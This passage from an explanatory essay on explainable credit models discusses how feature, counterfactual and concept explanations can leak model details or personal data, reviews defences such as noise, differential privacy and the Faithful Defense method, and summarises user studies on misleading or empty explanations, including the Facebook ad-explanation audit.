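An opponent can even use counterfactuals to copy some types of model exactly. Oksuz and colleagues report that Khouna and colleagues reconstructed decision trees and random forests (collections of such trees) this way, although they assumed the opponent could ask for the nearest counterfactual within a chosen range, which few real services would allow.

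### Separating the explanation from the queries

Lists of important features are closer to what a lender might send, and here the evidence of leakage is weaker. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) developed an attack that uses such lists to decide what to ask next. The opponent submits a record, sees which features mattered most for the prediction, changes those slightly and submits the altered records. After enough rounds, they train a copy of the model on all the answers.

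The explanations came from two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of a record, and reports a weight and an interval for each important feature. The attack worked well on several kinds of simple model. 100 queries were enough to make a close copy of a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data.

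AUTOLYCUS failed on images when the explanations described individual pixels. In their survey, Oksuz and colleagues suggest that the level at which an explanation describes things can matter more than the method that produced it. This is only mildly encouraging for a lender that wants to use concepts, because "existing debt", unlike a single pixel, means something to opponents as well as applicants.

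AUTOLYCUS combines explanations with a particular way of choosing queries, so its success doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack's components separately on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model. It first replaced the most important features with features chosen at random, which made almost no difference on average. Compared with random choice, using the SHAP rankings lowered agreement between copy and original by 0.16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.77 to +1.35, and using the LIME rankings lowered it by 0.64 points.

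The averages combine large effects in both directions. On mushroom data, SHAP rankings improved the copy of a decision tree by 9.8 points but made the copy of a logistic regression 11.2 points worse.

LIME's intervals were more useful to the opponent because their edges were good values to try. But by default LIME places these edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they contain no information about the model, and an opponent with similar data can calculate them. In one test, the service's own edges improved the copy by 40.9 points, and edges calculated from a single example of each class improved it by 40.7.

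The full comparison shows how much the leakage depends on the opponent.

| What the opponent uses | Average agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Features chosen at random | 68.8% |
| The service's feature rankings | 69.6% |
| The service's rankings and interval edges | 76.3% |
| Features chosen at random and the opponent's own edges | 76.8% |
| The opponent's own edges and better queries (CUTPURSE) | 80.1% |

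The full LIME explanation leaks 7.5 points when measured against an opponent who has no edges, but nothing when measured against one who calculates their own. Anyone measuring leakage should therefore use the best attack available without explanations as the baseline, or they will count information the opponent could have worked out alone.

CUTPURSE needs some suitable data, though. When Magara and colleagues gave the opponent examples of only 6 of 17 crops, or 4 of 10 digits, the service's edges were better by 5.4 points on average. The attack also did worse than AUTOLYCUS on entirely categorical data, where interval edges mean little.

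These results are probably encouraging for rankings of concepts, which are vaguer than rankings of features and so are unlikely to help this attack more. But AUTOLYCUS uses a ranking only to choose which feature to change next. An opponent who looked for the points where two concepts swap places, as in the worked model, would learn more from the ranking.

### What explanations reveal about people

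An explanation can also reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this by guessing that a person was in the training data if the numbers in their explanation varied little. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from, so small changes to those records usually have little effect on the prediction. Half the people in each test were in the training data, so blind guessing would have been right half the time.

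The rule worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170, but it did no better than guessing on census records and a smaller dataset about diabetic patients. The difference seems to come from overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. The shopping model classified all its training records correctly but only 75 percent of new ones, while the census model was right on 85 percent of each.

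Even where the attack worked, the explanations may have added little. Shokri and colleagues trained an attack on the explanation, the prediction and the model's loss (its error on that record) together, and it did no better than an attack that used only the most informative of the three. A lender with six features and many past borrowers is probably at little risk from this attack, because one borrower would hardly change the weights.

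Counterfactuals can also reveal who was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues, also in the survey, inferred this from the distance between a record and its counterfactual. On data about home equity credit lines, they identified about 5 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. For several other models and datasets, they did little better than guessing.

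Explanations that show past cases are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that explains a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. When the data had many features, an opponent could recover nearly the whole dataset by repeatedly requesting explanations, and unusual people and members of minorities were especially exposed. A lender using the version of TED that finds the most similar past cases should therefore show applicants only the resulting reason, not the cases.

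The applicants who receive the explanations are also at risk. Luo and colleagues reconstructed people's features from Shapley values produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. They generally recovered the features that mattered most to the model more accurately than the others. Neural networks were the most vulnerable type of model.

Concept totals protect the applicant less than they seem to. Suppose an opponent knows the weights in the worked model and sees that existing debt contributed exactly −0.9. They can't calculate card utilisation from this alone, but if the two debt features are independent and normally distributed, their best estimate is about +1.0, with a typical error of 0.35 standard deviations. Without the total, they would have guessed 0, with a typical error of 1. If they also know how many loans the person has, they can calculate utilisation exactly.

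Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex even from models that never used them. They got better results from explanations alone than from predictions alone. Adding the predictions to the explanations didn't consistently help and sometimes made the results worse, so the explanations were the main source of leakage in their study.

Grouping features doesn't remove this problem. If months at address and pawn-shop spending are both related to a person's age, the financial stability total can also be related to age. The total can't reveal more than its two parts would together, but it may reveal nearly as much.

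### Adding noise

One defence is to make explanations slightly wrong. The lender in the worked model could add random noise to each concept total before publishing it. But the applicant's existing debt total is only 0.2 worse than their payment record total, so the noise would sometimes reverse their order. An opponent can also average the noise away by submitting the same application repeatedly.

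| Typical size of the noise | Letters that put payment record ahead of existing debt | Answers needed to cut the typical error to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 100 |

An applicant gets one letter and must rely on it despite its errors, while an opponent can collect a hundred letters. The lender could add the same noise whenever it receives the same application, but the opponent could then get different noise by changing each application slightly.

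Adding noise to explanations also appears to offer little protection. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Yan and colleagues altered the explanations of image classifiers to mislead an attacker, the accuracy of the resulting copies changed by at most 0.65 percentage points. The AUTOLYCUS attack also remained effective against the countermeasures its developers tried.

Adding noise can stop one attack but barely affect another. SmoothGrad adds noise to a record many times and averages the resulting gradients. This prevented the opponent from working out who was in the training data in Shokri and colleagues' tests, but made practically no difference to how quickly the opponent copied the model in Milli and colleagues' tests. Shokri and colleagues also warn that SmoothGrad relies on unrealistic records, which may make its explanations less faithful.

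Better-targeted changes to an explanation can reduce what it gives away. Benhmida and colleagues tested 15 ways of explaining image classifiers, and tried limiting extreme values, hiding parts of the explanation and adding calibrated noise. These measures reduced leakage about who was in the training data by 46.5 to 95 percent, and made the explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average. Their tests don't show whether the same measures hinder copying.

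Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, though only about people's records. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, apply it to the data that a method like LIME uses to build explanations. The guarantee is

P(explanations | data) ≤ e^ε × P(explanations | data without one person) + δ

where P is the probability of producing a given set of explanations, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, removing one person changes the probability by only about 10 percent, apart from that allowance, so the explanations reveal very little about whether that person's record was there.

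Explanations match the model less closely when the privacy guarantee is stricter. Patel and colleagues measured how much less closely their private explanations matched the model than the best explanations of the same type did. On 1.5 million census records, this loss was 0.00026 with an ε of 0.1, and about 22 times as large with a stricter ε of 0.01. For film reviews, with an ε of 0.1, the private explanations and LIME's shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words.

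The guarantee also weakens with every explanation, because an opponent can combine them. A lender that sends thousands of letters has to set a total privacy budget and divide it among them. Patel and colleagues use less of the budget by reusing earlier explanations for similar cases. Once the budget runs out, they can build new explanations entirely from old ones, which reveals nothing more about the data but makes the explanations less accurate.

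Training the model itself with differential privacy can have far greater drawbacks. Patel and colleagues trained a network this way to judge whether film reviews were positive.

| Privacy setting (ε) | Accuracy on new reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 10 | 81% |
| No guarantee | 83.6% |

None of this stops a competitor from copying the model, but adding similar noise when generating counterfactuals can help. Ezzeddine and colleagues used differential privacy to generate counterfactuals, and copies trained on them were only slightly better than copies trained without counterfactuals. The private counterfactuals still had some use for applicants. Faithful Defense also changes the explanation, but it chooses among true reasons instead of adding noise.

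A lender has to protect both its predictions and its explanations. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that disguises a model's probabilities to hide who was in the training data. Their attack used the explanations to get around it, and still ranked a member of the training data above a non-member about 87 or 88 percent of the time. Adding noise to a letter also doesn't stop an opponent from deriving their own explanations from the decisions.

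### No direct test of concepts

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, and their list of the kinds of explanation that opponents used includes gradients, heat maps for images, LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals, influential training records and published surrogates, but no concept-level explanations. Parisini and colleagues and others have studied leakage in concept-based models, but their research is about extra information in the concept scores, not about opponents.

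Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attacks the same model with and without concept-level explanations, so the belief that concepts protect a model is mostly an inference. The inference is reasonable, because a ranking of three concepts contains far less information than six contributions, and even feature rankings didn't help the attack that Magara and colleagues studied. But nobody appears to have designed an attack specifically for concepts, and such an attack might do better.

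A lender could run the missing test on its own model. It would give an attacker the same starting data and number of applications each time, and vary only what the attacker receives: the decision alone, or the decision with ranked concepts, concept totals, or all the feature contributions. After 10, 100 and 1,000 applications, the lender would check how often the attacker's copy agrees with the model, counting refusals separately. Oksuz and colleagues recommend tracking agreement as the number of queries grows, because a single final figure may not show how many queries the explanations saved.

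The lender should run the test twice, once with an attacker who knows every feature and once with an attacker who doesn't know the model uses pawn-shop spending. If concepts protect the secret feature, the second attacker's copy should be much less accurate than the first's. The lender should also check whether the second attacker could tell from the letters that a feature was missing.

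## Giving a narrow exact reason instead of a broad one

Concepts protect a model by being vague. Faithful Defense, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, instead gives an exact but narrow rule. If a lender writes to an applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, a competitor who reads the letter can predict the decision for every applicant below that income. If the lender writes that it refuses everyone aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000, the reason is equally true, but the competitor can predict the decision for far fewer people.

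### Adding conditions to a rule

Faithful Defense works on decision sets, which *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) proposed as models that are both accurate and easy to understand. A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules, each with a list of conditions. The lender refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. A lender can convert a decision tree into a decision set by turning each path that ends in a refusal into a rule.

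The simplest explanation for a refusal is the rule the applicant met, but that gives away a whole piece of the model. Zhong and colleagues let the lender add to it. They call an explanation e faithful if it contains every condition of some rule r that the applicant met:

r ⊆ e

The lender picks the extra conditions from other facts about the applicant. If the rule is "income below $5,000", then "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation, but "age 20 or under" alone isn't, because the model doesn't refuse all young people. The lender needs to explain only one of the rules an applicant met, and Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons.

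The support of an explanation is the number of people in the lender's data who meet all its conditions. It estimates how much the explanation reveals, since an opponent who reads the explanation knows the decision for all those people.

### Finding the narrowest rule

The lender limits the number of extra conditions to keep the letter short, then looks for the ones that leave the smallest support. Suppose 1,000 people in its data have incomes below $5,000, and the applicant is 19, has a job and has little in savings.

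| Extra condition | Excludes, out of all 1,000 | Excludes, out of the 100 aged 20 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20 or under | 900 | 0 |
| Savings below $5,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Has a job | 300 | 60 |

The greedy method adds whichever condition excludes the most people, then counts again among those who are left. It starts with age, which leaves 100 people. Low savings would exclude more of the original 1,000 than having a job would, but nearly all the young people have low savings, so the method adds "has a job" next, which leaves 40.

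An extra condition excludes everyone who fails it, so

people left = people the rule covers − people who fail at least one extra condition

The rule always covers the same number of people, so leaving as few as possible means excluding as many as possible. This makes the task a case of the maximum coverage problem, a standard computer science problem of choosing a limited number of groups that together contain as many people as possible. Here, each group is the set of people who fail one condition. The proof uses De Morgan's law, by which failing "A and B" means failing A or failing B.

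Nobody knows a fast way to solve every large maximum coverage problem. The greedy method is fast, and it always excludes at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) as many people as the best choice would. But the lender cares about how many people are left, and the guarantee is weaker by that measure. If the best choice excludes 990 of the 1,000 people and leaves 10, a greedy choice could leave as many as 374 and still meet the guarantee.

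The lender can also find the best answer with integer programming, an exact search over yes-or-no choices. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this usually took seconds, while the greedy method generally took less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender sends it again, so an opponent who already has it learns no new rule.

### Tests on credit data

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, training a decision set on each and letting simulated attackers submit 2,000 applications. The attackers knew how common each value of a feature was, but not how the features went together. They chose their applications in one of three ways:

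- at random, outside the area that earlier explanations covered
- by active learning, which looks for the applications likely to be most informative
- by perturbation, which moves one feature of an earlier application just past a boundary in its explanation (trying $5,001, for example, if the letter said "$5,000 or less")

The attackers then trained a surrogate model on the answers. Because the explanations were exact, the attackers could also predict a refusal for anyone an explanation covered, even if the surrogate predicted otherwise.

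For comparison, other attackers received the model's full rule, the full rule with randomly chosen extra conditions, or no explanation. Some attackers that used perturbation received rules from LIME.

With up to three extra conditions, Faithful Defense's explanations covered fewer of the refused people than the full or randomly extended rules did, on every dataset and with every strategy. On the two larger datasets, attackers who received these explanations usually built worse copies of the model, even after 2,000 applications. Sometimes these copies were about as poor as those built without any explanations, so the explanations leaked almost nothing to those attackers.

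The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset, which has 480 loan applications. Zhong and colleagues infer that the method helps more when there is more data, though three datasets are limited evidence for this. Against perturbation, Faithful Defense protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 applications, but after that it did slightly worse in some tests. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of its rules, which an attacker can safely build into a copy of the model, unlike LIME's.

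LIME's rules were often false. The last column below shows how often they predicted a refusal for people the model approved.

| Dataset | Applications | Accuracy of the decision set | Accuracy of a random forest | False positive rate of LIME's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10,459 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 19.78% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 15.71% |
| Loan approval | 480 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 3.33% |

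Faithful Defense had a false positive rate of 0 on all three. This follows from the definition, because anyone who meets all the conditions in the explanation also meets the model's own rule. The randomly extended rules also scored 0. The false positive rate therefore measures whether a rule is true, but not whether every condition in it was relevant to the decision.

The tests also leave out an attack that the definition seems to allow. Every explanation contains a complete rule from the model, so an opponent can compare letters and keep the conditions they share. Suppose a 19-year-old's letter gives "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under", and a homeowner's gives "income below $5,000 and owns a home". The only shared condition is the real rule, with its exact threshold. An opponent wouldn't know which letters came from the same rule, and the lender's reuse of old explanations would slow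 them down. But someone with a few hundred letters could probably recover the most common rules.

### The condition that made no difference

The central objection to Faithful Defense is that it can cite the applicant's age as a reason when age played no part in the decision. The model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, whether they are 19 or 60. An applicant whose letter mentions age may well conclude that the lender discriminates against young people, or wait until they turn 21, apply again and be refused again. In the example above, the greedy method even gives having a job as one of the reasons for refusing a loan. It looks for conditions that few of the other people under the rule meet, and these can easily be odd.

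The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this problem with Wesley Salmon's example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so Jones won't, but the pills don't explain why. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Similarly, "Everyone aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000 gets a refusal" is true but doesn't explain the refusal.

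Zhong and colleagues defend their definition by pointing out that the lender could rewrite its model first. It could split the rule for incomes below $5,000 into two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for people over 20. The new model would make exactly the same decisions, and the rule this applicant met would mention age. Adding the age condition to the letter gives the same result as rewriting the model and quoting the new rule.

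This reply shows that the stated reason is true, and that "the rule the model used" depends partly on how somebody wrote the model down. But it would also justify adding any condition to the reason. The lender could split the rule by eye colour and tell applicants that it refuses brown-eyed people with low incomes. It could split the rule by sex, and its letters would then suggest discrimination that never happened. An applicant who differed only in eye colour or sex would fall under the other half of the split rule and still be refused the loan.

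Many researchers hold that explanations shouldn't depend on such rewriting. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this principle implementation invariance. It requires a method to attribute two networks' outputs to the same features if the networks give the same output for every input. Under this principle, splitting a rule can't turn age into a reason. The principle is open to dispute, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats choosing a method as choosing which principles to keep. But a lender that rejected this one would have to accept that the reasons it gives an applicant can change when a programmer reorganises the code.

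A stricter standard would rule out the extra condition. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) requires an explanation to be minimal, so that removing any condition would leave too little to guarantee the prediction. The paper warns that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. It also finds that the paths of decision trees nearly always contain unnecessary conditions, even in trees optimised to be small. A lender that copies its reasons from a tree may therefore mention irrelevant factors without meaning to. The paper gives fast methods for removing such conditions, which Faithful Defense adds on purpose.

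### How applicants might read the extra conditions

Zhong and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people, but studies of other explanations suggest that many applicants would be misled. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked what followed from them. Participants often read in information that the explanations didn't contain, especially when the explanations were easy to understand, and those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the limits. This evidence is indirect, because none of the explanations was a rule with extra conditions. But such a rule is easy to read, and someone who sees "age 20 or under" in it is likely to infer that age mattered. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from the social sciences, advises designers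 to consider what people could infer from an explanation, correctly or not.

Applicants probably wouldn't notice that the lender had narrowed the rule, either. For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgments of rules about subjects such as films and mushrooms. People did not find longer rules less plausible, and in two of the four subjects they preferred them. In a test with films, showing some participants how many films each rule covered made no difference to their preferences, even though one rule in a pair might cover 995 films and the other 55.

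Faithful Defense minimises a rule's support, whereas an earlier loan project that Rudin, one of its inventors, worked on tried to maximise it. In that project, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) assumed that lenders had no need for secrecy and looked for short rules that covered as many people as possible. One explanation given to an applicant was that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people with a poor external risk rating and card balances of at least 73 percent of their limits. Chen and colleagues state that users trust rules with more support. The film test gives some reason to doubt this, but an applicant still learns more about how the lender treats others from a rule that covers 700 people.

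The notice that Zhong and colleagues suggest doesn't solve the problem, because it covers missing reasons, not superfluous ones. A lender could add that some of the listed conditions may not have affected the decision. That would be honest, but the applicant still wouldn't know which conditions to check or contest. US lenders must also give reasons that describe factors they actually used.

A better solution is to narrow the rule without adding anything new. If the applicant's income is $2,800, the lender can say it refuses everyone with an income below $3,000. This is true, hides the real threshold and names only the factor that mattered. It can still mislead, because an applicant who raises their income to $4,000 will be refused again, so the letter should also say that an income above $3,000 may not be enough.

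### When a narrow reason is better

A narrow exact reason is the better choice if the lender already uses a small set of rules and wants to hide its thresholds more than its features. It is also easier to disprove. One approved applicant who meets every condition in the letter would show that the letter is false, while hardly any single case could disprove a broad reason such as "existing debt counted against you". But Chen and colleagues doubt that short rules make good credit models, because such rules ignore much of a person's credit history and give a yes or no where a loan officer would want a probability.

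The worked model adds up contributions instead of applying rules, but its refusals still have exact reasons. Suppose no applicant is more than two standard deviations from the average on any feature. Then the lender refuses everyone who does at least as badly as this applicant on four features: card utilisation of 1.5 or more, missed payments of 0.4 or more, months since the last missed payment of −0.6 or less, and pawn-shop spending of 1.0 or more. Even with the best possible values for loans and months at address, they would score −0.4. Every condition in this rule is relevant, and the rule covers at most about one applicant in a thousand if the features are independent and roughly normally distributed. Its thresholds are the applicant's own values, so it reveals little about the weights.

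But the rule has to mention pawn-shop spending. Someone identical to this applicant except for pawn-shop spending of −0.3 would get the loan, so a rule that left the feature out would also cover that person and be false. Zhong and colleagues say their method hides which features a model uses, because readers can't tell the real conditions from the added ones. That may be enough to protect an ordinary feature, but it does little for one that competitors have never thought of, since they can test every listed feature on their own data. Explaining the decision in general concepts protects such a feature better.

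Concepts are also better for applicants who want to know how to improve. Zhong and colleagues don't try to give this advice. They argue that people often can't change the features in a credit file, that the lender doesn't know how hard a change would be for them, and that such advice would reveal too much about the model.

The lender can combine the two approaches by stating an exact rule about concepts, without naming features or giving weights. In the worked model, the lender can say that it refuses everyone whose totals for existing debt, payment record and financial stability are all as low as this applicant's or lower. To be true, the rule must include financial stability, which the lender's original letter left out, because an applicant with the same debt and payment totals but a stability total of +0.67 would have got the loan. The applicant can't check the rule without seeing the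 totals, but an auditor could.

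## Checking whether people can use the explanation

A good explanation lets an applicant predict how the model would treat other applications, improve their own chances, and notice an error in their data worth contesting. An explanation can help with one of these but not another, so a lender has to test each separately. Fidelity measures can't replace these tests, because they compare the explanation with the model and don't measure what the applicant can do with it.

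### What the applicant in the worked model could do

Suppose the letter gives only "existing debt" as the reason. To test whether the applicant can predict the model's decisions from this, the lender could describe two people who match the applicant except for their debts. One has card utilisation 1.5 standard deviations lower, and the other has instalment loans 1.5 standard deviations lower. The model accepts the first with a score of +0.1 and refuses the second with −0.65. Both have less existing debt than the applicant, so the applicant can only guess which one got the loan.

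The same ambiguity matters when the applicant tries to improve. The table shows what happens if they change something by one standard deviation.

| Change | Score | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Fewer instalment loans | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Lower card utilisation | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Fewer missed payments and a longer time since the last one | +0.4 | 0.60 |

Neither debt change is enough to get the loan, but cutting card utilisation raises the probability nearly three times as much as cutting loans.

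"Payment record" is much better advice than "debts", even though it is just as broad. An applicant who reads "payment record" will try to pay on time, which eventually improves both features, so they don't need to know which one the model uses. An applicant who reads "debts" has to choose which debt to pay off first.

Now suppose the pawn-shop record belongs to someone with a similar name, and the applicant's true value is −0.3 instead of +1.0. With the right record, they would have scored +0.07 and got the loan. An applicant who reads "financial stability" can't discover the error. They will probably think of their job, their savings or their long stay at one address, and find nothing wrong. They won't know what to dispute, even if they have a legal right to contest the decision.

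### The case for concepts

Concept-based explanations are worth considering because lay people often struggle with raw features too, and more detail can make an explanation harder to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, people understood counterfactual explanations less well than lists of features, although counterfactuals are more specific.

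Wording also affects whether people can use an explanation. *MaNtLE* (2023) tested a program that describes a model's behaviour in plain sentences. In 46 percent of cases, crowd workers predicted the behaviour of income models more accurately after reading the program's explanations, compared with 15 percent for LIME and 19 percent for Anchors, which gives if-then rules. Plain sentences can still name features, so this result supports writing clearly, but not necessarily using concepts.

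*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept explanations more directly. In the study, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Some players saw only the recommended move, while others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards. Some could also change the concept values and see whether the advice changed.

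| Model giving the advice | Correct moves without concepts | Correct moves with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The improvement was barely statistically significant, and each group had only about 13 people. Blackjack is also an unusually easy case for concepts, because players can check them against the cards on the table, while a loan applicant can't see the lender's file.

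The same researchers asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose skin conditions from ten images each, with help from a model that diagnosed 70 percent of the images correctly. All the clinicians saw concepts and could adjust them. When they made no adjustments, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, which suggests they trusted it too much. Six of them also saw heat maps showing which parts of the image mattered. These six were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Experts may well benefit from both concepts and more detailed evidence.

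When people adjusted the concept values, the models' predictions mostly didn't improve, except for the less accurate blackjack model. Predictions had improved in earlier tests, in which a computer replaced wrong concept values with the correct ones. People and models apparently gave the same concepts different weights.

### Predicting a credit model

The best-known test with credit data, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020), used high-level explanations that group similar cases instead of features. The paper's method, MAME, starts with a separate explanation for each applicant and gradually merges them until one explanation covers everybody. The intermediate explanations cover groups of applicants whom the model treats alike.

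Thirty data scientists played the role of loan officers. Each saw four groups of applicants, with an explanation for each group produced by MAME or one of two other methods. They then assigned ten new applications to the groups and guessed the repayment probability the model had given each.

| Method | Mean squared error of the guesses | Applications assigned to the right group, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
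| MAME | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| SP-LIME (selected LIME explanations) | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Two Step (LIME explanations, grouped afterwards) | 0.109 | 0.7 |

A squared error of 0.033 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points, and 0.11 to about 33. MAME clearly beat the alternatives, but the alternatives may have been very poor. Someone who answered "50 percent" every time would also have beaten them, unless the model's predictions were typically more than 33 points away from 50. The study had no group without explanations and no group that saw the raw features, and its participants were data scientists, who are not typical borrowers.

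In a second study, an oil industry expert examined MAME's explanations of pump failures at 2,500 wells and found that the groups matched real groups of manufacturers. This is good evidence that high-level explanations can make sense to an expert, but it doesn't show that they help anyone else. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that detailed levels may reveal too much about a model, and suggest withholding some levels or limiting how many explanations each user gets.

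None of these experiments compared people who were given concepts with people who were given the features those concepts covered. Furby and colleagues describe earlier research on concept explanations as mixed, with people favouring them in some studies but not in others. The evidence doesn't yet show that concepts are more useful than a short, clearly worded list of features, though they may well be easier for lay people to understand.

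### Satisfaction without understanding

Asking applicants whether they liked the letter doesn't show whether they can use it, because people are often satisfied with explanations that contain no information. In a 1978 experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people using a library photocopier. When the job was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher mentioned being in a rush, and 93 percent if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

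*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Real and empty explanations also produced similar levels of trust. The groups were too small to prove much, but a larger experiment suggests the same.

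Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then took a test without help. During practice, a third got useful explanations, for instance that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The rest saw only the right answers.

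| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| None | 2.87 |

People who got useful explanations did significantly better than those who got empty ones. They also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people who got no explanations, but their average error was not significantly lower. Yet people were equally satisfied with the useful and the empty explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with the program that explained the answers was almost uncorrelated with how well they did.

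The useful explanations included a factor and the direction in which it pushed the answer. "Financial stability counted against you" gives a direction but hardly a factor, so it falls somewhere between a useful explanation and an empty one. A satisfaction survey wouldn't show how close it is to empty.

### Trust in a model that hides something

An explanation can also win people's trust by leaving out the part they would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students what a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't consider. The students wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and all rejected race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the factors the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether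 they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's decisions | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. The misleading explanations could match the model so closely because race and gender are correlated with other features. A lender that describes pawn-shop spending only as "financial stability" could have the same effect without meaning to, because applicants who would object to the feature never learn about it.

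Letting people ask questions may help. When the researchers let the remaining six students explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders, only one student trusted the model.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that over 200 participants trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as honest explanations of right ones. But in an image recognition experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Familiar concepts could therefore correct unjustified distrust of a good model, but they could also make a bad model look sensible.

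### The audit of Facebook's ad explanations

Facebook has given users broad reasons for the advertisements they see, and has done so on a very large scale. Users could click "Why am I seeing this?" and get a short explanation. It usually gave one reason, such as an interest in a subject, and then said there might be others, such as the user's age or location. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked whether these explanations were true and complete.

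To know the real reasons people were shown an ad, the researchers had to place it themselves. They first recruited 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The extension collected 26,173 ads. The researchers then bought 135 ad campaigns, chose the targets, and bid about three times the suggested price so that their volunteers would see the ads. Of these campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which gave the researchers 254 explanations to compare with the targets they had chosen.

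The researchers called an explanation incomplete if it left out characteristics the advertiser had used. They called it misleading if its definite reasons were correct but it also suggested a possible reason the advertiser had never chosen. Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Each explanation gave at most one characteristic as a definite reason, however many the researchers had targeted. The second part, which gave possible reasons, always mentioned age, gender and location, whether or not the advertiser had selected them.

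Worse, Facebook seemed to choose the most common characteristic, the least informative one for the user. Oana Goga, one of the researchers, gives an example in an article republished by Stuff. The team targeted people through a list of their email addresses and added interests in photography and Facebook. The explanation mentioned only the users' interest in Facebook, which they shared with 1.3 billion other people. It left out the email list and their interest in photography, which 659 million people had.

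This makes it easy for dishonest advertisers to hide that they are targeting people by a sensitive characteristic. They can add a very common characteristic, and the explanation will probably show only the common one. A lender would create a similar problem if it always gave the reason that applied to the largest number of refused applicants.

Facebook also had a page listing what it had inferred about each user. The page left out everything that came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, although brokers supplied 45 percent of the ready-made targeting characteristics in the United States. It often didn't show which of the user's actions had led to an inference. Users therefore couldn't find mistakes in the brokers' data or easily work out how to avoid an unwanted inference.

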